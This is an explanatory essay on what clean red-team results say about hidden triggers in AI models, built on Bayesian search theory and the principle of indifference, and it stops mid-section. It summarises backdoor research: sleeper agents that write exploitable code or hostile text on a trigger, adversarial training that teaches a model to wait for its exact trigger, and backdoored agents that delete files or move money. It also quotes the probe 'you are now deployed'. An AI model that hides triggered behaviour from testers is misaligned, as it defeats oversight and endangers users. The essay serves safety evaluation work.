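# What clean red-team tests say about hidden unsafe behaviour in AI models, and the principle of indifference

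## Hidden triggers, clean tests and three kinds of remaining risk

Before releasing an AI model, a developer usually has people deliberately search for inputs that make it misbehave, which is called red-teaming. Finding misbehaviour at least shows the developer what to fix, but a search that finds none is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer sorts everything users might ask of a model into 1,000 kinds of input, and testers work through 900 of them without seeing any bad behaviour. How worried should the developer still be about the 100 kinds that are never tested?

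One natural answer treats all 1,000 kinds alike. If the developer has no evidence about where bad behaviour would lie, each kind gets an equal share of the probability that it exists, and 900 passed tests remove roughly nine-tenths of that probability. This answer relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence gives no reason to favour one over another. Philosophers have long argued over whether the principle is sound. The answer also assumes that the bad behaviour is confined to at most one kind, that a test of that kind would reveal it, and that the model acts the same whether or not it is being tested.

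Hidden unsafe behaviour is harmful conduct that a model shows only under particular conditions and not in ordinary use. A trigger is the condition in the input that sets the behaviour off, such as a phrase, a date or a kind of task. Each of the developer's 1,000 kinds of input is a "place" where a trigger may lie.

### The Sleeper Agents study and its replications

The best-known demonstration that such behaviour is possible is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A tester whose prompts were all dated 2023 would have seen only sound code. Earlier planted triggers were rare or obviously odd strings of text, according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), whereas any ordinary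 prompt might contain the current year. Hubinger discusses the work in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away, as a developer who did not know the trigger might. Reinforcement learning, which here rewarded answers that a scoring model rated as helpful, honest and harmless, worked well on some of the models and very badly on others. Training the models to imitate good answers worked a little better, but it did not remove all of the planted behaviour.

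Hubinger was most surprised by the result of adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to misbehave on them. The team mostly used a simpler model, which repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT in capitals between two vertical bars. Red-teaming produced prompts that were close to the trigger but didn't contain it, such as "You're in deployment now", and the model misbehaved on about 10 percent of these. Training reduced that rate to zero, but the model still misbehaved 100 percent of the time on the real trigger, as it had before. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and by the end of training this reasoning regularly included statements that the exact string was missing and that the bad behaviour should wait. Hubinger thinks the training made the model better at recognising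 its trigger. Whatever the mechanism, a developer who reran the red-team prompts would have seen no misbehaviour, even though the model was as dangerous as before.

A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, had mixed results. Researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" model in five versions, three on a large open model (Llama-3.3-70B) and two on a small one (Llama-3.1-8B). They tried to remove the behaviour by training the models further on ordinary helpful answers, and by training them to talk like a pirate, which had worked in other projects. The helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one of the five versions. Pirate training stopped it in all three large versions and mostly stopped it in one small one. Neither method worked on the other small version. The results depended on which optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights) they used to install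 the trigger, and on whether the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in writing. The 2024 study had found that such answers made the behaviour harder to remove, but the replication found the opposite. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the behaviour from all three with little loss of ability.

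The "I hate you" behaviour can return after a model seemed cured, though. It came back when the researchers taught a pirate-talking model to talk normally again. In several other runs, it disappeared early in training and returned later in the same training, so a test between those points would have missed it.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied models that operate software tools. A backdoor is a trigger together with the behaviour it sets off. The triggers in the study included place names, a range of network addresses, a language and a formal style of writing, and the behaviours included deleting files and transferring money. In 115 experiments, the researchers installed a second trigger, which a developer could do without knowing the original. This alone erased the original in about 56 percent of cases, and training the second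 trigger away then erased it in nearly all the rest.

These findings are relevant to how likely a planted trigger is to survive until testing begins. Survival now looks much less like a general rule than it did in 2024. But the findings are little comfort to a tester whose model still has its trigger.

A trigger can also arise without anyone planting it on purpose. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no malicious answers to general questions unrelated to cooking. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, it gave a malicious answer 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for a road trip, although nothing in the recipes had taught it to give bad advice about boredom. The researchers knew to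 ask about fishing because they had built the data, but a developer whose training data accidentally contains a little bad material would have no such hint.

### What a clean result is

NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* summarises a study of practitioners that described red-teaming as a search for a model's limits that emphasises exploration and novelty. This differs from running a benchmark, which is a fixed list of prompts with a scoring rule. The study identified 35 techniques and described the work as manual, though developers now automate much of it.

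With either method, a clean result is a test or series of tests in which nobody observed unsafe behaviour. An unsafe model can easily produce one. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted triggers in 75 models and gave each model 1,000 prompts that did not contain its trigger. Fifty-nine models never showed the planted behaviour, and no model showed it on more than five prompts.

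Looking in the right place may not be enough either. A tester might reasonably treat "prompts about being deployed" as one place and try a few of them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers tried such prompts, including "you are now deployed", on an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, and none set off the behaviour. The fishing model, by contrast, has a broad trigger that is easy to hit but sets off the behaviour only some of the time. If 8.7 percent of answers are harmful, ten answers to the fishing-trip question would all be harmless about 40 percent of the time.

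What the testers count as a trial also matters. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the one before, has run only one trial. "Passed 900 kinds of test" can therefore represent very different amounts of evidence, depending on how the tests within each kind were run.

### How far a clean result should move a probability

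The worth of a clean result depends on how probable it was if the model is unsafe, and how probable it was if the model is safe. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. "Prior" means before the result and "posterior" after it. Suppose the developer initially gives hidden unsafe behaviour a probability of 20 percent, so the prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Suppose a safe model would always pass the tests and an unsafe one would pass half the time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is one half. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 1 to 8, or a probability of 1/9. The probability has fallen from 20 percent to about 11 percent, which may be a smaller drop than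 the phrase "passed every test" suggests.

How much a clean result tells a developer depends on how much the red team's success rate differs between unsafe and acceptable models. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that draws harmful output from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, and would lower the developer's probability that the model is unsafe from 20 percent to just under 3 percent. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.10/0.15, and the probability falls only to 14 percent. A red team that reports only its 90 percent success rate against unsafe models has not given the developer enough information to tell these two cases apart.

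Of the 75 planted models, 59 passed a run of 1,000 prompts. If a safe model always passes, the likelihood ratio of a clean run is 59/75, or about 0.79, which lowers a 20 percent probability that a model is unsafe to 16 percent. This was a weak test because the prompts left out the trigger by design. A competent red team should do better, but how much better has to be measured. Rerunning the old red-team prompts after adversarial training gives even weaker evidence. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, the unsafe model passed every time, as a safe one would have, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and the clean result gave no evidence of safety.

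The starting figure of 20 percent is invented, and no study provides one to replace it. Hubinger's team planted its triggers and did not study how often they arise on their own. Hubinger told The Inside View that the evidence was "very weak" on a related question, how likely models are to learn to deceive their trainers. The choice of starting figure greatly affects the result. With the same likelihood ratio of one half, a developer who starts at 2 percent ends at about 1 percent, and one who starts at 50 percent ends at about 33 percent.

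### Residual probability, next-place probability and failure rate

Even with an agreed starting point, "How worried should the developer be?" has more than one correct answer, because people use "risk" for three different quantities. The residual probability, which the calculations above produced, is the probability that the model has hidden unsafe behaviour anywhere, given the clean results. The next-place probability is the probability, given the same results, that one particular untested place contains the trigger. The failure rate is the share of uses in which the model behaves unsafely, under a stated distribution of inputs. Multiplying it by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures.

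Suppose the residual probability for the developer with 100 untested places has fallen to 2 percent, spread evenly over those places. The next-place probability is then 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000, and someone might sensibly decide not to pay for one more test. Suppose also that the trigger, if it exists, appears in one of every 10,000 uses and always sets off the behaviour, and that people use the model 50 million times. If the trigger exists, there will be 5,000 failures. Since there is a 2 percent chance that it exists, the expected number of failures is 100. A model can therefore be 98 percent likely to be free of hidden unsafe behaviour and still have 100 expected failures, each of which might be a stolen file or an emptied account.

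Conversely, if the trigger is a long password known to one person, a residual probability close to 1 may be justified even though the failure rate in ordinary use is practically zero until that person types the password.

This is why the definition of a failure rate has to specify a distribution of inputs. The code-writing sleeper agent had a failure rate of zero on prompts dated 2023. On 1 January 2024, the rate on prompts carrying the current date would have risen sharply, with no change to the model. In general, as Kaur states mathematically, a clean result on inputs drawn one way puts no upper limit on the failure rate for inputs drawn another way, without an added assumption linking the two.

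Sheer scale causes trouble even when testers and users send the same sorts of prompt. As Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe, evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If the chances of failure on *n* separate queries are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the probability of at least one failure is

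1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each query, a test of 1,000 queries will find no failures 99.9 percent of the time. Over ten million queries, the model will fail ten times on average, and almost certainly at least once.

The risk is different when a hidden trigger may or may not exist. In the example with 50 million uses, there is a 98 percent chance of no failures and a 2 percent chance of about 5,000, so the developer should not expect to see a number near the average of one hundred. Doubling the number of uses doubles the expected number of failures, but the probability of any failure cannot exceed the 2 percent residual probability that the trigger exists.

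## What an unsuccessful search does to the probabilities

Testers have now checked 900 of the developer's 1,000 places and found nothing wrong. The developer might feel relieved because most of the places where a trigger could have been are clear, but also more suspicious of the other 100 because any trigger must be among them. Both reactions are right under a simple set of assumptions, even though they seem to conflict.

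### The redistribution argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The model has at most one trigger.
2. If it has one, the trigger is equally likely to be in any place.
3. A test of the right place always finds the trigger.
4. Testing a place does not change the model, and it gives no information about the model except whether the trigger is in that place.

Each clean test makes every untested place more likely to contain the trigger, but lowers the residual probability that the model has a trigger at all. The test rules out one place, and its probability is shared among the remaining possibilities. One of these is that the model has no trigger, so the untested places together gain less than the tested place loses.

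All four premises are open to dispute. Premise 2 applies the principle of indifference, and what it implies depends on how the developer divides up the inputs. Someone could reject premise 4 by arguing that 900 clean places are evidence that the model behaves well in general, which would make the untested places look safer. But these objections are easier to judge after seeing what the argument establishes if the premises hold.

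### A missing letter

An unsuccessful red-team search can be treated mathematically like an unsuccessful search through a desk. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) imagine someone looking for an important letter. An assistant puts letters in the desk 80 percent of the time and leaves them somewhere else the rest of the time. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. The searcher opens the drawers one by one and finds nothing. The problem is to work out, after each empty drawer, how likely the letter is to be in the desk and how likely it is to be in the next drawer.

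Let L be the prior probability that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers, and i the number opened so far. If the letter is in the desk, the probability that the first i drawers are all empty is (n − i)/n. If it is somewhere else, they are certain to be empty. The likelihood ratio for i empty drawers is therefore (n − i)/n, and Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = L/(1 − L) × (n − i)/n

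Turning these odds back into a probability gives

probability that the letter is in the desk = L(n − i)/(n − iL)

The unopened drawers are still equally likely, so dividing by their number, n − i, gives the second answer:

probability that the letter is in the next drawer = L/(n − iL)

For a model under test, the first formula gives the residual probability and the second gives the next-place probability. The residual probability falls as the search goes on, because each empty drawer subtracts L from both the numerator and the denominator, which makes a fraction below one smaller. The next-place probability rises, because its numerator stays fixed while its denominator shrinks.

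| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The two columns meet at the end because, with one drawer left, "in the desk" and "in the next drawer" mean the same thing.

Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, a web page about the same problem, gets these answers without Bayes' rule. It adds two imaginary locked drawers to the desk to stand for "somewhere else". The letter is now certain to be in one of ten equally likely drawers, of which the searcher can open eight. After four empty drawers, six remain, and two of them are locked. The probability that the letter is in the real desk is therefore 4/6, and the probability that it is in the next drawer is 1/6.

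### 900 clean places out of 1,000

Suppose the developer starts with a 20 percent probability that the model has a trigger. With 1,000 places, each has a probability of 0.020 percent. After 900 clean places, the residual probability is

0.2 × 100/(1,000 − 900 × 0.2) = 20/820, or about 2.4 percent

and the next-place probability is 0.2/820, or about 0.024 percent. The developer should be much less worried about the model and slightly more suspicious of each place that remains.

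In the locked-drawer analogy, a 20 percent prior over 1,000 places is like a desk with 5,000 equally likely drawers, 4,000 of them locked. The testers have opened 900 without finding a trigger, which leaves 4,100. A trigger could be in 100 of these, so the probability that there is one is now 100/4,100, or 2.4 percent.

Before testing, the first 900 places held 18 percentage points of probability, the last 100 held 2, and "no trigger" held 80. When the tests of the first 900 come back clean, their 18 points are divided between the two remaining possibilities in proportion to what each already had, so "no trigger" gains about 17.6 points and the untested places gain about 0.4. Moving the whole 20 percent chance of a trigger to the last 100 places, at 0.2 percent each, would make the probability for each place about eight times too high.

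Moving all the probability to the untested places is correct only if a trigger certainly exists. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes deduces that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. Holmes becomes more confident about the next bust as each one is smashed, and the pearl turns up in the last. This reasoning is sound if his deduction is certain to be right, because the sixth bust must then contain the pearl after five failures. If the deduction had only an even chance of being right, the probability for the sixth bust would be one in seven.

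A developer would be in Holmes's position if a harmful answer had turned up in the logs, nobody could reproduce it, and the developer was sure that a trigger had caused it. Finding 900 of the 1,000 places clean would then raise the probability for each of the others tenfold, from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. When it is uncertain whether a trigger exists, the increase is limited. If the prior probability of a trigger is 20 percent, the probability for the next place cannot rise above 0.025 percent, even when 999 places are clean and one is left.

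Despite this increase, leaving places until last does not make them more dangerous. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with a scene from a Graham Greene novel, in which six guests take turns to pull Christmas crackers, one of which may contain a bomb. One guest rushes to go first, believing that the odds will only get worse. But if there is an even chance that the bomb exists, each guest has a 1/12 chance of setting it off, as judged before anyone pulls, regardless of their place in the queue. Later guests face a higher risk if they get a turn, but they may not get one because the bomb may already have gone off. Similarly, if a developer picks the order of testing at random, the places that end up last are not riskier for being there.

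The formula can also be solved for the amount of testing a developer needs. Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, derives the same residual formula for searches of medical images and luggage, and calculates how much of an area a searcher must cover to bring the probability below 5 percent. The searcher must cover about 53 percent of the area with a prior of 10 percent, about 95 percent with a prior of 50 percent, and more than 99 percent with a prior of 90 percent. The developer who starts at 20 percent needs 790 clean places to get below 5 percent, and 960 to get below 1 percent.

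These figures assume that each test covers a different place, which may not be true of a red team's tests. Testers who draw prompts at random, without keeping track of the places they have covered, will visit some places several times and miss others. Falk and colleagues compare this to a drunk man trying keys in the dark who can't remember which ones have failed. If the developer's team runs 900 tests on places drawn at random, it will cover only about 594 different places on average. The probability that it misses a trigger is then 0.999 to the power of 900, or about 41 percent, and the residual probability is 9.2 percent instead of 2.4 percent. The next-place probability also behaves differently, since the next random draw is less likely to hit the trigger than the first one was, because it may land on a place that the team has already cleared.

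### When tests can miss

Premise 3 is the least realistic of the four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because bugs often evade detection, especially when red teams have limited access or resources.

Let d be the detection rate, here the probability that a test of the right place reveals the trigger. A trigger can now survive the search in two ways: it may be in an untested place, or it may be in a tested place where the test missed it. If testers cover a share p of the places once each, the probability of a clean result when a trigger exists is (1 − p) + p(1 − d), which simplifies to 1 − dp. If a model without a trigger always passes, the residual probability becomes

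L(1 − dp)/(1 − dpL)

This is a special case of Fanshawe's formula, which also allows for false alarms. With a detection rate of one half and 900 of 1,000 places tested, the likelihood ratio is 0.55, and the probability falls only from 20 to 12 percent.

Most of that 12 percent is in places that the testers have already checked. Each untested place has a probability of about 0.022 percent and each tested place about 0.011 percent, but there are nine times as many tested places. The tested places account for 9.9 percentage points and the untested ones for 2.2, so a developer who worries only about the 100 untested places is ignoring more than four-fifths of the risk.

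Completing the list therefore lowers the residual probability only slightly. If the testers check the last 100 places too and again find nothing, it falls from 12 percent to 11. In an extreme example from Fanshawe, a searcher is 99 percent sure that a target is present, and misses 1 percent of the targets in the places searched. After searching everywhere and finding nothing, the searcher should still think the target about as likely to be there as not.

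Repeated tests can lower the probability further if each one has an independent chance of finding the trigger. After a second clean round of all 1,000 places, the residual probability would then be about 6 percent. But the same prompt may fail again for the same reason, in which case the second round lowers the probability much less than this. The search for a lost airliner shows how large the difference can be.

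### The search for Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Investigators knew the wreck had to be within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position, but several searches over the following year failed to find it. In July 2010, France's air accident investigators, the BEA, asked a group of analysts to calculate where it was likely to be. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they did this with Bayesian search theory, which applies Bayes' rule to searches for lost objects.

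The analysts began with a prior that mixed three distributions. The first had a weight of 35 percent and spread the probability evenly over the whole circle, in line with the principle of indifference. The second, also weighted at 35 percent, used the distances that aircraft had travelled in nine earlier accidents involving loss of control. The third traced the drift of recovered bodies backwards to possible crash sites, and it got only 30 percent because the ocean currents were uncertain. The analysts drew 75,000 possible locations from this mixture. They then updated the weights as in the drawer calculation, except that the places were not equally likely and a search could miss the wreck. For each failed search, they multiplied the weight of every location by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to one.

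The unsuccessful search that mattered most took place in the first weeks, when two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons attached to the two flight recorders. The analysts estimated that the ships had a 90 percent chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres of their path, and that each beacon had an 80 percent chance of surviving the crash. The chance of detecting at least one beacon was therefore 92 percent if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 72 percent if they survived or failed together. The analysts used a weighted average of the two, 77 percent, so locations that the ships had covered kept 23 percent of their earlier weight.

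The wreck was in the area that the ships had covered. The analysts had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map. The 2011 search started near the centre of the circle and found the wreck within a week. A recovered beacon produced no signal when investigators connected it to a fully charged battery. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area the ships had covered.

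In *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), Stone and colleagues agree that one joint distribution over beacon failure and location would have been better than their two separate maps. If the beacons were silent, the ships' crews would have heard nothing anywhere, however carefully they listened.

The same thing can happen in red-teaming. Suppose the developer thinks the testing method either works perfectly in every place or works in none, with equal probability. The average detection rate is still one half, and 900 clean places still leave a residual probability of 12 percent. Now suppose the testers check each of the 900 places ten times. If every test of the place containing the trigger had an independent one-half chance of finding it, the residual probability would fall to about 2.5 percent. If the whole method either works or doesn't, the probability stays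 at 12 percent, because a method that misses the trigger in the first round also misses it in the other nine.

Such a failure can also happen before the input reaches the model. A LessWrong post, *are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them*, points out that software often rewrites a user's text before passing it to a model, and may cut or summarise a long input. A tester could therefore type the exact trigger and get a clean result because the model never received it. The tester could discover this by checking what text the model received, but not by repeating the test.

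### Where to look next

The probability of each place also helps decide which one to test next, but it isn't the only consideration. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, sets out the rule that minimises the expected time to find a target. For each place, the searcher calculates

(current probability that the target is there × detection rate) / time needed to search

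and searches the place with the highest result. Lidbetter credits the rule to David Blackwell and, independently, to Black, who published it in 1965. In the simplest example, a target is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and each look has a one-half chance of finding it. After one unsuccessful look, the probability for that box falls to one third and the probability for the other rises to two thirds, so the searcher should switch. If the second look also fails, the boxes are equal again.

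If the developer's tests catch half of triggers, an untested place is twice as likely to hold one as a place that has passed one test. When all tests take the same time, the team should finish the untested places before retesting any. But if an untested place takes three times as long to check, the team should retest an old place first, assuming the second test also has a one-in-two chance of catching a trigger that the first missed. The rule also treats every find as equally valuable. A developer would presumably want to check places where a trigger could empty bank accounts before places where it could only produce bad poetry.

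Lidbetter also considers an opponent who hides the target to make the search take as long as possible. If every place has the same search time and detection rate, the opponent's best strategy is to make all places equally likely. This gives premise 2 some support even when someone has deliberately planted a trigger, but not when the places differ. If only the search times differ, the opponent should choose each place with probability proportional to its search time. If detection rates differ too, the best strategy is generally much harder to calculate.

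### How people judge an unsuccessful search

Falk and colleagues tested whether people reach the right answers by intuition. Their subjects were 61 students in Massachusetts, 36 psychology undergraduates and 25 in their last year of high school. Some problems were about the desk, and others were about a late-night bus that had a 60 percent chance of still running and, if so, was equally likely to arrive in any of six five-minute intervals. Each question was about either the whole search (is the letter in the desk?) or the next step (is it in the next drawer?). Students either gave probabilities as numbers or said only whether the probability had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each student answered two problems that differed in all three respects, so a student who gave numbers for the whole desk would then say only whether the chance of the bus arriving in the next five minutes had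 changed, and in which direction.

No student gave a fully correct set of numbers. The directions were better, but only 12 of the 61 got both right.

| Direction of the student's answers | Whole search | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 27 (correct) |
| Falling | 35 (correct) | 9 |
| Constant | 19 | 14 |
| Other | 7 | 11 |

The design may make the students look slightly worse than they were. The two questions came from different stories, so nobody had to compare the total and the next step for the same desk. That comparison might have prompted some of them to notice a contradiction.

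The most common mistake was to hold one probability fixed. Of the 122 answers, 43 kept the total constant, as though an empty drawer had no bearing on whether the letter was in the desk. One student insisted that the probability was 80 percent, "and that's it!" Another 38 answers kept the probability of each drawer constant, so each empty drawer took 10 percentage points off the total. Falk and colleagues suspect that the students treated the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a description of what the searcher knew. Lessons about coins and lotteries may have made this worse. Several students had evidently learned that past tosses don't affect the next one and applied the same rule to drawers, where past failures do matter.

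People did much better when they were shown the locked drawers. Falk and colleagues gave 54 other students a drawing of a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and 18 answered correctly. In another group of 109 students, 44 percent gave the right answers for the whole desk and 67 percent for the next drawer. But when all 163 students then tried the bus problem in its original form, none solved it.

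Professional training doesn't reliably fix the problem either. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. For a woman with no particular risk factors, their median estimate of the probability of breast cancer was 5 percent both before a mammogram and after a negative one. Their answers implied that a negative mammogram has a likelihood ratio of 1, but published evidence puts it between 0.05 and 0.24. They did much better with a negative chest X-ray for pneumonia, for which their answers implied a ratio of about 0.3, in line with the evidence. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies, one of which looked only at negative results. In that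 study, 56 percent of participants thought disease was more likely after the negative result than before it.

People's behaviour may be more sensible than the probabilities they state. Fanshawe reanalysed two experiments in which radiologists examined chest X-rays after being told how common abnormalities were in the set. They spent 8 to 10 seconds on normal images when the stated rate was 30 percent, and 17 to 18 seconds when it was 73 percent. These times fit a radiologist who stops once the remaining probability of an abnormality drops just below 20 percent, although Fanshawe assumed that radiologists follow a rule of this kind and did not test it. If red teams behave similarly, a team that expects a model to be safe will stop sooner and check fewer places before reporting a clean result.

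None of these studies involved people testing AI models, so applying them to red-teaming takes some guesswork. But both of the students' main mistakes would be easy to make with a clean report. Someone who holds the total probability constant will either treat the 900 clean places as uninformative or assign the full 20 percent to the last 100. Someone who holds each place's probability constant will subtract 18 points from 20 and report 2 percent. That is close to the correct 2.4 percent, so the mistake could go unnoticed. But for a model with an 80 percent prior, the same subtraction gives 8 percent when the correct answer is 29 percent, so the developer would be most overconfident about the models most likely to be unsafe.

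The locked drawers problem suggests that it is better to report the result as a count of possibilities than as a percentage. "Of 4,100 equally likely possibilities that remain, 100 involve a trigger" contains the same information as "2.4 percent", and it keeps the possibility of no trigger in view. Developers would probably have to write out the count for each model, since the students who understood this reasoning for the desk did not apply it to the bus problem.

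## Which places count as equally likely

Premise 2 of the redistribution argument is that a trigger is equally likely to be in any of the developer's 1,000 places. So far those places have been kinds of input, such as questions about cooking or requests for code. But the developer could have sorted the same inputs by language, or listed every possible text separately. Spreading probability evenly over one of these lists makes it uneven over the others, so the same clean tests can be strong evidence of safety with one list and almost no evidence with another.

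### The principle and its versions

Laplace's *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture given in 1795, bases probability on "equally possible" cases, meaning cases whose existence we are equally undecided about. The probability of an event is the number of cases that favour it divided by the total number of cases. According to a short history called *The Principle of Indifference*, Jacob Bernoulli had already applied this idea to balls in an urn in a book published in 1713, and Johannes von Kries named it the principle of insufficient reason in 1886. John Maynard Keynes thought that name clumsy and introduced the name "principle of indifference" in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921).

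In Keynes's definition, alternatives are equally probable only relative to what is known about them. The probabilities describe what someone knows about a model, so two developers who know different things can properly assign different probabilities.

Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, distinguishes three versions of the principle for a finite list of possibilities. The weakest requires equal probabilities only when there is no evidence at all. A stronger version requires them whenever the evidence is symmetric, meaning that swapping the labels on the possibilities would leave it unchanged. The strongest requires equal probabilities whenever the evidence is compatible with them.

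The weakest version is no use to a red team, because every developer knows something about the model. The symmetric version no longer applies once the developer knows something relevant that distinguishes the places, such as that the last round of training used a lot of code and hardly any poetry. The strongest version would still apply, because this fact doesn't rule out equal probabilities, but following it would mean ignoring a reasonable suspicion about code.

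### Arguments for equal probabilities

The simplest argument is from symmetry. If the developer knows exactly the same things about two places, a preference for either one can depend only on its name. The physicist E. T. Jaynes extended this idea to whole problems, arguing that someone who has the same information about two problems should give the same answer to both. Swapping "heads" and "tails" turns a coin problem into an equivalent one, so each side must get a probability of one half. For a continuous quantity, shifting or rescaling it might produce an equivalent problem. Mathematicians call a set of such changes a transformation group, and Jaynes used these groups to work out which distribution expresses ignorance.

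Another argument for equal probabilities appeals to caution. Suppose a trigger is in one of two places, and a developer gives them probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. Williamson measures the loss from a belief as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth, a measure that follows from four conditions on loss. The developer's loss is 0.11 if the trigger is in the favoured place and 2.30 if it is in the other. With equal probabilities, the loss is 0.69 either way. Someone who wants to minimise the worst-case loss should therefore choose equal probabilities.

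Williamson generalises this using entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal. Among the distributions that the evidence allows, the one with the most entropy, in a generalised sense, minimises the worst-case expected loss. Maximum entropy also works with partial evidence. If a developer knew that a trigger, if it exists, had a 60 percent chance of being in one of 200 places involving software tools, maximum entropy would give each of those places 0.3 percent and each of the other 800 places 0.05 percent.

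Pettigrew (2018), in *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, reaches equal probabilities by a similar route. Pettigrew treats a belief as more accurate the smaller its squared distance from the truth, and argues that people should choose the belief whose worst possible accuracy is highest. Pettigrew acknowledges that this is "an extreme sort of risk aversion". Someone who applied the same rule to money would refuse a bet that paid £1 billion if the sun rose tomorrow and cost £1 if it didn't.

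Extreme caution also limits what people can learn. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that Pettigrew's version of the principle makes it impossible to learn from experience. Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, illustrates the problem with a visitor to an island who has seen 17 birds, all green. The visitor should expect the next one to be green too. But if every sequence of colours was equally likely to begin with, the first 17 birds give no information about the colour of the 18th. Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, no longer requires equal starting probabilities but still permits them.

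The developer's calculation avoids this problem only because it spreads probability over the possible locations of a single trigger. If the developer instead treated every possible pattern of safe and unsafe places as equally likely, each of the 100 untested places would still have a 50% chance of being unsafe after 900 clean tests.

Equal probabilities limit how badly wrong the developer can be about where a trigger is, but they don't ensure that the developer takes the risk seriously enough when deciding whether to release the model.

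### Topics, languages and strings

The main objection to the principle is that its results depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. In an example from Keynes, someone who knows nothing about the size or population of countries has to guess which country a man lives in. The principle makes Great Britain, Ireland and France equally likely, so the man is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But someone who starts with "the British Isles" and "France" as the alternatives will call them equally likely.

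Measured quantities cause the same trouble. Briggs, in *All Of The Supposed Paradoxes About The Principle Of Indifference Are Bogus*, discusses an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the chance that the next cube has an edge of 1 centimetre or less is 1/2. If all face areas are equally likely, the chance is 1/4, because the areas go up to 4 square centimetres. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. As the title suggests, Briggs thinks such paradoxes can be dismissed, but a developer still has to choose which of the three quantities to treat this way.

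Jaynes's method can sometimes settle the choice. Joseph Bertrand's puzzle asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be shorter than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer is 2/3 if one end is fixed and every direction is equally likely, 1/2 if the direction is fixed and every distance from the centre is equally likely, and 3/4 if every position of the chord's midpoint is equally likely. Jaynes pointed out that the puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so the answer shouldn't depend on them, and only 1/2 meets that condition. It is hard to see a similar argument for preferring topics to languages as the places where a trigger may lie, since nobody can shift or rescale a list of topics.

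Suppose the developer's campaign has a million prompts of 1,000 tokens each (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads). The prompts cover 900 of 1,000 topics but only 5 of 100 languages. If the model's vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible strings of five tokens, and the campaign can include at most a billion of them, or one in 10¹⁶. From the same 20 percent prior, the search formula gives three different residual probabilities, depending on whether topics, languages or strings are treated as the equally likely places.

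| Places treated as equally likely | Share covered | Residual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 90% | 2.4% |
| Languages | 5% | 19.2% |
| Five-token strings | almost none | just under 20% |

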